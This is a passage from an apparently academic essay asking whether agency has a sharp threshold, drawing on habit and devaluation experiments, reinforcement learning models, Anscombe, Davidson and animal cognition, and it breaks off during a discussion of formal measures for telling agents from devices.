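The devaluation test is more informative when a rat presses less than when it presses as much as before. A rat that presses less must have used what it knew about the outcome, while unchanged pressing could have several causes. *Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition of goal-directed and habitual decision-making* criticizes the common practice of defining habitual control as a loss of goal-directed control, which does little to explain what habit is.

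A rat may keep working for a food that has made it ill because it has not yet discovered that it dislikes the food, rather than out of habit. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After one session in which this earned them sugar solution, half the rats became ill immediately and half six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sugar. The next day, the rats that had fallen ill immediately performed the second action less than the others, but the first action just as often. In a second experiment, rats that tasted the sugar again after their illness performed the first action less too. The first action therefore depended on the sugar's value and was not a habit, but the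 rats had to taste the sugar again to learn its new value. *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) argues more generally that researchers mistake goal-directed actions for habits when devaluation is ineffective.

### People under time pressure

Habits seem common in everyday life, but in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) found only one experiment that had produced a habit in people through long training in a laboratory. In that experiment (Tricomi and colleagues, 2009), 31 people pressed keys to earn two snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they had had enough of it. People with three days of training adjusted their key presses less afterwards than people with one day.

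De Wit and colleagues failed in five attempts to get a similar result. In one experiment, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks. A white shape on the left of the screen warned of a shock to the left wrist, which they could prevent by pressing the left pedal, and the right side worked the same way. One group had two trials with each signal and the other had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students they had done so. A student acting from habit would have kept pressing the pedal for that wrist, but longer training didn't make this more likely. Longer training also made no difference when a loud noise replaced the shocks, in a task with rewards, or in two attempts to repeat the 2009 experiment.

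People may have had too little practice to form habits, since thirty-three trials are very few compared with the number of times most people have locked their front door. But that can't explain the two failed repetitions, which used a task that had worked before. People may also form habits in these experiments but easily override them, because someone who has just heard that a wrist is safe only has to remember it for nine test trials.

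*The evaluation of devaluation* describes an experiment in which Hardwick and colleagues (2019) limited the time people had to think. People learned to make a particular response to each of four images, practising for one session or for four days. The experimenters then changed the correct response for two of the images. People who had practised for longer gave the old response more often, but only when they had to respond very quickly. Luque and colleagues found that, under time pressure, people took longer to respond correctly when an outcome had lost its value, and that this delay grew with training. So a person can pass a yes-or-no test of goal-directed control while a habit is still slowing them down.

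This evidence shows more clearly that practised responses come to mind quickly than that they ignore outcomes. Changing which response is correct is different from changing what an outcome is worth, and people may just be slow to recall the new rule. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026) compared the two kinds of test directly. When the correct response had changed, people made habitual responses most often with only 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to prepare, and less often with more time. When an outcome had lost its value, they made habitual responses more often as they got more time. Some of this difference may come from how often people managed to respond at all, but the two tests can hardly be interchangeable measures of habit.

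Other recent results are also mixed. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) produced habits through longer training with a phone game, but the most engaged players tended to stay goal-directed despite more practice and more rewards. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) produced inflexible responses in about an hour, but excluded roughly half the participants in one experiment and 30 per cent in another. Some earlier research suggested that stress makes people rely more on habit, but *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control* (2025) found no such shift. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026) had 60 people perform practised sequences in which the habit sometimes agreed with the goal and sometimes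 conflicted with it, and concluded that the way the two interact depends on the context. Human habits are probably real, but nobody yet has a reliable way to measure how much of a person's behaviour comes from them.

### Two values for one lever

Reinforcement learning, the study of how animals and programs learn from rewards, has a mathematical version of this distinction. A model-free learner stores a single value for each action and adjusts it after each result. A model-based learner stores what each action leads to and calculates the action's value from what that outcome is worth now. Psychologists often identify habitual control with model-free learning and goal-directed control with model-based learning.

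A simple rule for the model-free learner is:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

Here α sets the speed of learning. If α is 0.1 and a pellet is worth 1, the value of pressing rises from 0 to 0.65 after ten pellets and to 0.99 after fifty. If the rat then stops liking the pellets while in another cage, the stored value stays at 0.99, because the rule changes it only when the rat presses. A model-based rat calculates a value of 0 the first time it sees the lever again.

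Most animals seem to do some of both, and so do people. In an experiment that Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published in 2011, people chose between two options, A and B. Each option usually led to its own second stage, where they could win money, but in 30 per cent of cases it led to the other option's stage. Suppose someone picks A, unexpectedly lands in B's usual stage and wins. A model-free learner picks A again, because A paid off. A model-based learner switches to B, which is more likely to lead back to the place with the money. People's choices showed both tendencies, and Daw and colleagues described them with a weighted average:

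combined value = w × model-based value + (1 − w) × model-free value

The weight w is 0 for someone who relies only on stored values and 1 for someone who relies only on expected outcomes.

Suppose that a rat has gone off its pellets, so that pressing the lever has a model-based value of 0, and that long training has left it with a model-free value of 1. Pressing costs the rat 0.5 in effort, and it presses if the combined value is higher than that. The last column adds some randomness, as Daw and colleagues also did, so that the rat usually but not always does what is worth more:

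| w | Combined value | Combined value minus cost | Does the rat press? | Chance of pressing with some randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | Yes | 82% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Either | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.2 | No | 27% |

The weight changes smoothly, but without randomness the behaviour flips at w = 0.5. A gradual change in what causes an animal's behaviour can therefore produce a sharp change in the behaviour itself. The flip doesn't mark a natural boundary between habit and goal-directed action, because its position depends on the penalty for pressing. If the penalty were only 0.1, the rat would keep pressing until w reached 0.9. *Hierarchical Action Control* (2019) describes a common view that something similar happens during training, with the habit growing stronger until it exceeds the influence of the expected outcome and controls the behaviour.

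With randomness, the rat presses at an intermediate rate. This fits the 1981 result, in which devaluation reduced the rats' pressing without stopping it. *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Processes*, a set of lecture slides, quotes Dickinson's later speculation that the remaining presses were habitual. Butterfill (2022), in *Lecture 02*, concludes that only the processes behind an action are habitual or goal-directed, and that one action can involve both kinds. A press with an intermediate w is therefore a blend of two mechanisms, like the arm's response to a push, which does not by itself amount to an intermediate degree of agency.

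Reading w as a measure of habit is also risky. In the phone study, people who relied more on model-free learning were more goal-directed in the devaluation test, while model-based learning made no difference. That analysis was exploratory, but its result is the opposite of what most researchers would expect. Also, before the illness, a well-trained rat gives pressing a value of about 1 by either method, so its w doesn't affect its behavior.

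### Learning as the line

The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that behaviour becomes action through learning. One of his examples in *Machines, Plants and Animals* (1999) is a bird that eats a poisonous monarch butterfly, gets sick, and then avoids monarchs. After the bird has been sick, the brain state that indicates a monarch starts to make the bird stay away, because it indicates the kind of butterfly that made the bird sick. What the state indicates therefore helps explain the bird's behaviour, much as a person's beliefs help explain theirs. The bird can also make mistakes, and will avoid a harmless viceroy butterfly because it looks like a monarch.

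A thermostat contains a strip of metal that bends with the temperature and switches on the heating. An engineer gave the strip this job because it indicates the temperature. Dretske says something similar about plants, whose inner states got their jobs from natural selection. An inner state gets its job from what happened to the individual itself only through learning. On this view a gut bacterium isn't an agent, however well it finds sugar, because its ancestors' success explains the connection between its receptors and its flagella.

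Dretske's criterion counts the overtrained rat's lever pressing as a clear case of action, even though psychologists contrast such pressing with goal-directed action. The learning he describes is very close to Thorndike's, in which rewards strengthen a link between a situation and a response. The sight of the lever makes the rat press because, throughout its training, that sight indicated a chance of food. The devaluation test differs because it concerns whether the rat would press if the food were worth less to it now, while Dretske's criterion concerns how the rat came to press.

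In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024), Patrick Butlin assumes that there are several forms of agency. He argues that artificial reinforcement learning systems, including model-free ones, meet plausible conditions for a minimal form because they learn to produce outputs that do well by some measure of success. He thinks that systems which use a model to look ahead can do more, and that it is reasonable to say they act for reasons. This is a thin sense of the phrase. Such a system picks an action because of the outcome it predicts, but it needn't be able to think about, defend or reject its reasons.

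Learning could still set a threshold for agency even though a stored value rises gradually from 0 to 0.99. A weak link can owe its existence to past rewards as completely as a strong one, so the rat's tenth press could be as much an action as its five-hundredth. Dretske's threshold is probably blurred for behaviour that is partly inborn. A kitten pounces without any lessons and gets better with practice, and any rule for how much of the pounce must come from practice before it counts as something the kitten does seems arbitrary.

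Dretske's criterion has a more serious problem at the start of learning. Before a rat has earned a pellet, it explores the box, sniffs the lever and presses it. No reward has yet given any inner state the function of causing that press, so by his criterion the first press doesn't seem to be an action. Yet a rat exploring a new box looks like a good example of an animal acting. One could reply that the rat learned to explore before it entered the box, but a newborn animal must also explore for a first time. Learning from results may well be sufficient for a simple kind of agency, but it seems less likely to be necessary.

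Model-based control partly avoids this problem, because it lets a creature use what it has already learned to do something new. The driver who takes an unfamiliar road to avoid a school has never been rewarded for taking it, but he knows roughly where it leads. This is a good reason to treat looking ahead as a real addition to an agent's powers, as Butlin does. But looking ahead also comes in degrees, since a model can cover one step or twenty and can be more or less accurate.

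### Whether a habit is a lesser action

Butterfill uses habits that seem to conflict with what people want to challenge the idea that an action is an event suitably connected to an intention. In one study he cites, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more of it than other people did, even when it was stale and they disliked it. If they were acting, and their habit led them to eat against their intentions, then an action doesn't need an intention. Defenders of the idea could restrict it to intentional action, but Butterfill thinks they would gain little by doing so.

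The popcorn example doesn't quite prove his point. Disliking popcorn is different from intending not to eat it, and people often intend to finish things they aren't enjoying. The eaters may also have intended each reach into the bucket. A better example would be someone who has firmly decided not to eat any more and then finds their hand back in the bucket. This does happen, and it is much more natural to say that the person did it absent-mindedly than that it merely happened to them.

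A gradualist might say that such behaviour is action, but less so than a considered choice. Nelson's example of a light switch makes this harder to accept. Suppose a woman comes home every evening and flicks the switch in her dark hall out of habit. One evening she knows the bulb has gone, but flicks the switch anyway. If acting from habit makes something less of an action, her flick was also less of an action on all the other evenings, when it was exactly what she would have chosen to do. Only the flick with the dead bulb was a mistake, and a mistaken action is still an action. The habit lacks one kind of control, in that it doesn't adjust straight away when its outcome loses its value.

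A habit does adjust in time. In the earlier example, the rat with w = 0.2 starts with a combined value of 0.8, but each press without food reduces the stored value by a tenth. After five such presses the combined value is 0.47, less than the cost, and the rat stops. Repeated failure never stops a knee jerk. A habit is therefore less flexible than a choice based on expected outcomes but far more flexible than a reflex, which supports gradualism about control.

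Dung goes further and makes this kind of flexibility part of agency, since he rates systems as highly goal-directed only if they choose actions for their expected outcomes. That may be reasonable for comparing whole systems, but it gives odd results for particular actions. A learner driver thinks about what the clutch will do at every gear change, while an experienced driver changes gear from habit. By this standard, the learner's gear changes involve more agency, though the experienced driver has much better control of the car.

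## Intention and reasons as the dividing line

An experienced driver changes gear out of habit, while a learner has to think about it. If a passenger asks why they changed down, both can answer that there is a hill ahead. Elizabeth Anscombe based an account of intentional action on questions like the passenger's, and Donald Davidson then based an account of agency on intentional action. By their standards, both gear changes are actions, and the learner's is no more of an action than the experienced driver's.

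### Anscombe's question

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. It clearly applies if the person can answer with a reason, such as the hill. Singh, in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, sets out three circumstances in which it doesn't:

- The person didn't know they were doing it. Suppose someone sprays grass killer on their lawn, thinking it is weed killer. If a neighbour asks why they are spraying grass killer, the question will only alarm them. They are spraying the lawn intentionally, but they aren't intentionally spraying grass killer.
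- The movement was involuntary, like the jerk that sometimes goes through the body as a person falls asleep.
- The person can offer only evidence or a cause. Someone who knocked a cup off the table because a noise startled them can explain what happened, but had no reason for doing it.

Anscombe allows "For no particular reason" and "I was just doodling" as answers when someone is asked why they are doing something. She compares them to answering "None" when asked how much money is in her pocket, because the question still applies in both cases. So a person can act intentionally without acting for a reason, as Singh points out, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Anscombe with equating the two. Doodling for no particular reason would therefore count as agency if the threshold were intention, but not if it were acting for a reason.

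Anscombe thinks "for no particular reason" doesn't always make sense as an answer to why someone did something. If a man collected all the green books in his house, spread them out on the roof and said he had no particular reason, nobody would understand him. She also argues that if people never had any other answer to give, there would be no intentional action, so the occasional action without a reason depends on a background of actions with reasons.

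O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, objects to the comparison with the money. Zero is an amount of money, so "None" answers "How much?" But "No reason" isn't a reason, so saying it corrects the person who asked "Why?", much as saying "I didn't steal the tarts" corrects someone who asks why you stole them. On this view, "Why?" doesn't, strictly speaking, apply to idle but intentional finger-drumming.

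A follower of Anscombe could reply that the question still brings out the drummer's knowledge that she is drumming and isn't doing it for anything else. O'Brien answers that this knowledge would then be what distinguishes intentional action, and the question would contribute nothing. She suggests that "Why?" is nearly always a fair question to ask adults for a different reason, which has to do with adults rather than with intentional action. Adults can weigh things up, and they seldom act unless they see some point in it.

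The objection seems right, but it counts more against a threshold at reasons than against one at intention, because O'Brien agrees that the drumming is intentional. It also suggests that someone who defends the reasons threshold should look for it in a being's abilities rather than in each of its actions.

### Three ways to spill coffee

Davidson's criterion makes a person the agent of whatever they do intentionally under some description. Applying it to his three versions of the spilled coffee gives these results, alongside the answers the man might give to Anscombe's question:

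| What happens | "Why are you emptying your cup?" | "Why are you spilling the coffee?" | Is the spilling his action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He pours the coffee out on purpose | "It's cold" | "It's cold" | Yes |
| He pours it out, thinking it is tea | "It's cold" | "Is it coffee?" | Yes |
| Somebody jogs his hand | "I'm not, you pushed me" | "I'm not, you pushed me" | No |

A simpler rule that people do only what they intend would get the middle case wrong, because the man doesn't intend to spill coffee. He is still the agent of the spilling because it is the same event as emptying his cup, and being the agent of an event under one description makes him its agent under every description.

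The same reasoning applies to larger accidents. Davidson imagines a naval officer who presses a button to summon a steward with a cup of tea, but the button fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*. The officer sank the ship, though he intended only to order tea. If a wave had thrown him against the button, the ship would still have sunk, but he would not have been the agent. Mistakes such as misreading a sign also count as actions, because the person is intentionally reading the sign, even though nobody can intentionally misread one.

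On this criterion, agency has no degrees. What someone does is an action if it is intentional under at least one description, and further intentional descriptions make no difference. A man who flicks a switch may also light the room and alert a prowler, but flicking the switch is no more of an action if he intended both results than if he intended neither. Careful deliberation beforehand doesn't make it more of an action either.

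The criterion is only as sharp as the notion of intention, and Davidson admitted that he had explained something obscure by something more obscure. He looked for a mark of agency that didn't mention intention and tried causation. Causation explains why the officer is the agent of the sinking, since his pressing the button caused it, but not what makes pressing the button his action. So if intentions turned out to differ only by degree from simpler states, Davidson's criterion would offer no independent reason to think agency had a sharper boundary.

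Davidson and Anscombe also differ about what an agent has to know. Davidson describes a man who is trying to make ten carbon copies as he writes. The man can't tell whether the pen is marking all ten sheets, but if it is, Davidson thinks the man may be making ten copies intentionally. Anscombe's question seems not to apply, because the man doesn't know that he is making ten copies. Both would still agree that he is writing intentionally, and so is acting. Davidson requires only that the agent know what he is doing under some description.

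### Idle fingers and angry scissors

That requirement has an odd consequence for idle movements. A man who taps the table without noticing doesn't know, under any description, that he is tapping, so by Davidson's criterion he isn't acting. If he then notices and carries on, he is acting, although his fingers may be moving exactly as before.

A defender of the criterion can accept this. Once the man has noticed the tapping, he is letting it go on when he could stop it, and that does seem to make it his in a way it wasn't earlier. But the defender must then also accept that O'Shaughnessy's sub-intentional acts aren't acts at all. How serious an objection that is depends on how sure one is that an unnoticed movement of the tongue is something a person does, and most people probably aren't very sure.

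Angry and affectionate behaviour is a harder test because people know that they are doing it. In 1991 the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse used the term "arational actions" for actions such as gouging out the eyes in a photograph of someone one hates, jumping for joy, and tearing one's clothes in grief. Bloom's *Explaining Emotional Outbursts* lists her three conditions: the action is intentional, the person doesn't do it for a reason, and the person wouldn't have done it without being in the grip of an emotion. A woman who gouges out the eyes in a photograph of her rival needn't believe that she is harming the rival or that her action is good in any way.

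*Voodoo dolls and angry lions* describes two main kinds of reply to Hursthouse. Michael Smith and Peter Goldie defend the traditional view that a desire and a belief explain actions like this one. On a simple version, the woman wants to scratch out the eyes and believes that moving the scissors in a certain way will do it. This is true, but it explains how she scratches out the eyes better than why she wants to.

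Other philosophers explain such actions by the emotion itself. Some of these actions may resemble what animals do when something blocks their motives or when two motives conflict, as when a cockerel breaks off from a fight to peck at the ground. If so, some adult intentional behaviour is more like the cockerel's pecking than like choosing a route.

Neither reply gives much support to the view that agency requires acting for a reason. If a reason is only a goal plus a belief about how to reach it, the woman has one, but so does a cat that paws at a cupboard to get at its treats. If a reason must count in favor of the action from the woman's own point of view, she may well have none. Davidson's criterion for agency is less vulnerable to this problem because it requires only an intention, but it faces the same problem if one adds his earlier view that acting intentionally is the same thing as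 acting for a reason.

### Cats, dogs and what they believe

Davidson and Anscombe disagree about whether animals act intentionally. Davidson held that only people have the beliefs and desires that intentional action requires, because having them requires language. *Rational Animals* (1982) discusses a dog that chases a cat, loses sight of it and barks up an oak. We would naturally say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. If the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and the same tree the cat climbed last time, we can ask whether the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. Davidson saw no way to answer such questions for a creature without language, and suspected that such a creature has no beliefs. He also argued that a believer must understand that beliefs can be false, and thought this too required language.

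Anscombe thought animals could have intentions but not express them. Aucouturier (2021) quotes a passage in which she denies that a cat hunting a bird expresses an intention by the way it moves, even though it intends to catch the bird. Marcus, in *Anscombe and the Difference Rationality Makes*, explains why the cat has this intention. We can ask why a crouching, slinking cat is moving like that, and "It's stalking that bird" answers the question. The answer describes the same behaviour more broadly, in terms of its purpose, and is correct partly because the cat can see the bird.

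The right ventricle of the heart also does one thing in order to do another, since it pumps blood into an artery to get it to the lungs. Marcus thinks the ventricle has no intentions because it doesn't know anything. He even argues that the cat knows it is stalking, since its stalking explains why it slinks instead of scrambling. That last step is doubtful, because the stalking may control how the cat moves without the cat knowing that it is stalking. But the comparison with the heart still gives Anscombe's followers a way to include cats without including every organ that has a function.

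In *How to Ascribe Beliefs to Animals* (2022), Newen and Starzak argue that Davidson's standard is too high even for people, who often cannot say exactly how they were thinking of something. They propose a graded notion of belief, with simple beliefs at one end and beliefs that require language at the other, and support it with evidence from rats and scrub jays.

The jays show what a simple belief might look like. In an experiment Clayton and Dickinson published in 1998, jays hid peanuts and wax worms in different places. Jays prefer worms, and when they could search after 4 hours, they looked where they had hidden the worms. After 124 hours, jays that had learned that worms rot looked for the peanuts instead, while jays that hadn't had the chance to learn this still looked for the worms. The best explanation seems to be that each bird kept track of what it had hidden, where and how long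 ago, and combined this with what it had learned about worms. We can ask whether a jay has information about the worms that it can use in new combinations, even if it may be hopeless to ask whether it thinks of them as larvae.

This is a good answer to the argument about the oak. It doesn't address Davidson's other claim, that a believer must understand that beliefs can be false, but that claim is hard to argue for unless one already thinks that only fairly reflective creatures can have beliefs.

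### Lowering the threshold for intention

Once cats can have intentions, a threshold at intention needs a new position. O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, tries to find one. She starts with purposeful behaviour that the creature's own states help to produce and guide, provided that those states are about the world, and adds further conditions:

1. The creature can be flexible when something gets in its way.
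2. It can revise its information in the light of new information.
3. It has desires, or something like them, which lead to behaviour in combination with its information.
4. It has some independence from desires that nature or a designer gave it.
5. It is itself in control of what it does, and isn't merely a place where one event causes another.

O'Brien imagines a bee that keeps flying at nectar behind a barrier despite ample evidence that it can't get past. If detecting nectar triggers the flight directly, the bee has no desire that evidence could switch off, so it isn't an intentional agent. In her other example, a cat stalking a pigeon sees a large dog, gives up, and lies down in the sun to wait for the dog to go. She is inclined to count the cat as an intentional agent.

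The fifth condition is the hardest to apply. O'Brien describes a computer that, in a certain state, has an 80 per cent chance of suppressing a desire its designer gave it and a 20 per cent chance of acting on it. The computer pursues goals, and its designer doesn't determine whether it acts on the desire. She doubts that the computer itself is therefore in control. Her doubt is reasonable, because adding randomness to a system makes its behaviour less predictable without making the behaviour any more its own. But O'Brien doesn't claim to have an account of what else is required.

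Her first four conditions make a poor threshold if thresholds are supposed to be discovered. The first requires "a degree" of flexibility and the fourth a certain degree of independence, so somebody has to decide how much is enough. She excludes the bee on the grounds that a category covering both insects and adult humans would support few interesting generalisations. That is a sensible reason for drawing a boundary, but someone interested in different generalisations could draw it elsewhere.

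Defenders of the standard conception can keep the threshold where it is by conceding that the conception describes only one kind of agency. The remaining dispute is whether the agency of beings who can reason is a separate kind or just the part of a scale that philosophers happen to find interesting.

### When the agent seems to be missing

David Velleman argues that even people who meet the usual conditions for intentional action sometimes fail to take part in it. In a paper from 1992, he imagines going to meet an old friend to settle a small disagreement. The friend's remarks irritate him, his replies get sharper, and they part in anger. Later he realises that over the previous weeks his grievances had hardened into a resolution to end the friendship, and that this was what made his replies so hurtful. He might well say that it was his resentment speaking and not him. The argument goes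 roughly like this:

1. His desires and beliefs caused an intention to end the friendship, and the intention caused the hurtful remarks.
2. According to the standard theory, that is all it takes for him to act intentionally.
3. But he didn't take part in what happened. His resentment did it.
4. So the standard theory leaves out the agent.

Velleman concludes that the agent's part must be played by a further motive that the agent can't disown. He proposes the desire to act in accordance with reasons. A person can step back from resentment and ask whether it is a good reason to say something. But if they step back from the desire to act on reasons and ask whether there is a good reason to have it, they are already acting on that desire.

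According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alfred Mele finds this misguided. Agents deliberate and decide, and desires do neither, so a desire could be the agent only metaphorically. He also rejects the third step, because the man did take part in the quarrel, though in a defective way.

Mele seems right about this. The friend could reasonably expect an apology, and "It was my resentment speaking" would be part of a good one, but it would be strange to offer it as proof that somebody else had spoken. By contrast, a man who spills something because somebody jogs his hand has little or nothing to apologise for.

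Velleman could fairly answer that his subject is human action at its best. In *Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, he also writes that an agent can act out of motives without acting for any reason, because being motivated doesn't require responding to anything as a justification. By that description, someone who acts only out of motives is still an agent. Acting for a reason therefore marks a difference between two ways of acting, and a threshold for agency itself would have to be lower.

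Christine Korsgaard also sets a high standard. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she argues that a movement is an action only if it comes from the person as a whole rather than from some force within them, and that people unify themselves by acting on principles they can endorse. Someone who simply follows their strongest urge lets that urge determine what they do. But people who act badly seem to be acting too, and Korsgaard explains this by comparing bad actions to bad houses. A house that lets in the rain is bad by a standard that comes from what houses are for, but it is still a house. Similarly, an action that fails to unify the person is defective, but it is still an action.

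Korsgaard accepts that action comes in degrees. The better an action unifies the person, the more fully it is an action. She also counts other animals as agents, because instinct does for them roughly what principles do for people. So her view has a scale with a maximum, as straightness does, and people who cite her in support of a sharp line at reason use only part of her view.

### Adding reason or transforming the animal

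Even if reasoning doesn't mark where agency begins, it might still make human agency different in kind. That depends on whether richer forms of agency just add powers to the simpler forms or change them, a question Ferrero raises.

Matthew Boyle's *Additive Theories of Rationality* (2016) criticizes the first answer. An additive theory starts with an account of perception and desire that would suit any animal, then adds a separate ability to reflect, which monitors and regulates both. Boyle finds two problems with this approach, which he compares to problems in Descartes's view that mind and body are separate things.

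The first problem is how the reflecting part of a person interacts with the animal part. Suppose a man wants the last beer in the fridge, then remembers that his flatmate has been saving it. If his desire is the same kind of thing as a thirsty animal's, it seems that reflection could only hold it back, as people hold back a sneeze. But often the thought that the beer isn't his changes how he sees it, and he stops wanting to take it. The second problem is how the two parts make up one person. If the reflecting part oversees an animal's urges from outside, it is hard to explain why he should say "I want a beer" rather than "it wants a beer," as he would say of a dog.

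The interaction problem is less decisive than it looks. A rat's desire for pellets also changes when the pellets make it ill, and nobody credits the rat with reflecting on reasons. An additive theorist can therefore start with desires that already respond to information, and let reflection supply more of it. But this doesn't capture why the man stops wanting the beer. He thinks taking it would be unfair, which is a judgement about justification rather than information about the beer. Still, Boyle's objection is strong against a theory that treats desires as urges unresponsive to information, and weaker against one that begins with the sophisticated desires many animals seem to have.

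To explain the transformation, Marcus proposes that a human intention is a judgement that something is to be done, and so can exist without any behaviour. He rejects the suggestion that only people have intentions or know what they are doing. A cat held back from a mouse may still intend to catch it, but then it is struggling or waiting for its chance. A person can decide on Monday to deal with the mouse on Friday, and neither do anything about it nor think about it in between.

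Marcus says he wants to draw the line and isn't concerned with which animals are on which side. Some evidence suggests the line may not be clean. In 2006 Mulcahy and Call reported that bonobos and orangutans took a tool away with them and brought it back an hour later, when they could use it to get food. Some did so after 14 hours, overnight. An ape was presumably not doing anything about the food while it slept. It may have had an intention that lasted until morning, or it may have seen the tool when it woke and remembered what it was good for. If the intention lasted, apes have at least a short-range version of what Marcus describes.

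### Why a change in kind can be gradual

Learning to read is a useful comparison. Before a child can read, the writing on a cereal packet is a pattern of shapes to her. Afterwards she can hardly look at it without reading it. Learning to read changes what she sees when she looks at print, rather than simply adding a separate ability to her eyesight. But she learns over months, a few letters at a time, and on many of those days it would be hard to say whether she can read.

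Reason could have transformed animal agency gradually. "Different in kind" describes how a creature's abilities are related once they are in place, not how fast they developed. So a gradualist can't refute Boyle by pointing out that humans evolved by small steps from animals that couldn't reason, and Boyle's supporters don't need to find a generation in which reason suddenly appeared.

The comparison also shows that the argument doesn't rule out agency without reason, since a child who can't read yet can still see. If reason transforms agency, then there are two forms of agency, as Marcus says. Showing that only the rational form is agency would take a further argument, and neither Marcus nor Boyle offers one. In the passage Marcus quotes, Boyle says that animals without reason can also be agents, do things and pursue goals.

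Gradualists still face a problem if people's desires and habits differ in kind from other animals', because a scale that places a man above a cat then isn't measuring more of the same thing. One reply is that much in people seems not to have been transformed. The short-latency reflex in the arm, for instance, works much as it does in a monkey. Habits are less clear. A woman who flicks a light switch out of habit can be as unreflective as an overtrained rat, but when the bulb is dead she can also laugh at herself and decide to buy a new one.

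### Children, apes and reasons

Studying children is a good way to look for a threshold, because they begin life unable to give reasons and later learn to. In a 2008 study, Klossek, Russell and Dickinson gave young children a version of the devaluation test used on rats. The children touched pictures on a screen to see cartoon clips, then watched one of the clips until they were bored. Children older than about two touched the picture for that clip less often afterwards, while younger ones kept touching both pictures about equally. So children seem to choose actions for their outcomes from about the age of two, when most are still very bad at explaining why they did something. Setting the threshold for agency at either ability would exclude things younger infants plainly do, such as reaching for a toy.

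Michael Tomasello makes a similar case about evolution in *The Evolution of Agency* (2022). He distinguishes four forms of agency, each of which adds a layer of control over the ones below it, and uses living animals as models for the ancestors in which each appeared. Lizards pursue goals. Squirrels and other mammals are intentional agents, which can also plan and hold back a response. Great apes are rational agents, which monitor their own decisions. Humans are also socially normative agents, who hold themselves to shared standards.

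An experiment by Call and Carpenter (2001) illustrates what monitoring a decision might involve. They hid food in one of several tubes and let chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-old children choose one. The subjects usually chose at once if they had seen where the food went, but if they hadn't, they often bent down and looked through the tubes first. This suggests that the apes could tell whether they knew enough to choose. A sceptic can say that an animal that doesn't know where the food is just searches, without thinking about what it knows.

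Gradualists often cite Tomasello, but his account is an ordered series of kinds of agency rather than a simple scale. It also has a lower threshold, because he doesn't count the simplest animals, such as tiny roundworms, as agents. His account still counts against a single threshold at "intention and reasons", because it puts a very long stretch of evolution between squirrels that can plan and people who can demand a justification from each other.

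Hans-Johann Glock goes further in *Can Animals Act for Reasons?* (2009) and questions whether acting for reasons is special to people. He takes reasons to be facts about the situation, not states of mind. A dog that hears its lead rattle and runs to the door is responding to the fact that it is about to go out. It can't reflect on this fact as a reason, but Glock holds that acting for reasons and reflecting on them are separate abilities. Ferrero partly agrees, allowing that a dog chasing someone may have reasons without being aware of them as reasons.

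Much human behaviour supports Glock. A driver who brakes because the car in front has slowed doesn't usually think about the slowing as a reason. If acting for a reason required that thought every time, people would rarely act for reasons. The defender of a threshold has to say that acting for a reason requires only the ability to have the thought, which the driver has and the dog lacks. This is consistent, but it draws the line between agents rather than between actions. The driver's braking and the dog's running might then be alike in every respect at the time, and differ only in what the driver could say afterwards.

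A further question is whether the abilities of a reasoning agent always occur together. O'Brien compares her cat with a hungry child who reaches for an apple but leaves it when she notices a friend frowning, because the apple is the friend's. Unlike the cat, the child treats something as a reason, thinks about her own conduct, sees that she has a choice, and regards herself as open to criticism. If having one of these abilities meant having all the others, there would be a strong case for a dividing line.

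Some of these abilities are connected. Nobody can see themselves as open to criticism without treating something as a reason against what they did. But a creature could recognise that it has two options without having any idea of criticism, and apes that check a tube before choosing may be doing something like that. The evidence from apes and young children therefore fits a cluster of partly separable abilities better than it fits a single step.

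The practice Anscombe started from, asking for and giving reasons, is the best candidate for a threshold. It requires language and other people to talk to, so a creature with neither can't take part at all. Small children blur this line as they learn to join in, but it is a reasonable threshold for being answerable for what one does. It is too high a threshold for agency, since a cat can stalk a pigeon without being able to explain why.

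## Measuring agency from behaviour

A cat can't explain why it is stalking a pigeon, so an observer has to judge from its behaviour whether it has a goal. People do this informally, and several groups of researchers, most of them in AI, have tried to do it with formulas. Each formula combines a model of the situation with a record of behaviour or the results of experiments, and gives either a number or a yes-or-no answer. Most of these numbers measure something other than the amount of agency.

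### How probable it is that something is an agent

Imagine a triangle that moves around a grid, one square at a time, and ends up at a red balloon. It may have been heading for the balloon, or it may have been following a rule such as "go straight on and turn left at walls", which happened to take it there. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, calculate which explanation fits better. An "agent" hypothesis describes a system by what it is trying to achieve, and a "device" hypothesis describes it by a rule that connects its inputs to its outputs. Each hypothesis has a likelihood, which is how probable the observed behaviour would be if the hypothesis were true. If the two were equally probable beforehand, Bayes' rule gives:

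P(agent, given the behaviour) = L(agent) / (L(agent) + L(device))

Suppose the triangle's path has a likelihood of 0.02 on the agent hypothesis and 0.005 on the device hypothesis. The probability that the triangle is an agent is then 0.02 / 0.025, or 0.8.

This probability measures confidence that the triangle is an agent, not how much agency it has. A birdwatcher can be 80 per cent sure that a distant bird is a heron without thinking it is only partly a heron. The probability also rises as evidence accumulates, without the triangle becoming any more of an agent. If its next stretch of movement is again four times as likely on the agent hypothesis as on the alternative, the probability rises to 0.94, and after a third such stretch it is 0.98.

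In Orseau and colleagues' experiments, a triangle moved around a grid with four balloons. The agent hypothesis was that the triangle was heading for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. The device hypothesis was that each move depended only on the previous move and on what was directly in front of the triangle.

| What the triangle did | Probability that it was an agent |
|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Almost 0 |
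| Followed the walls | Almost 0 |
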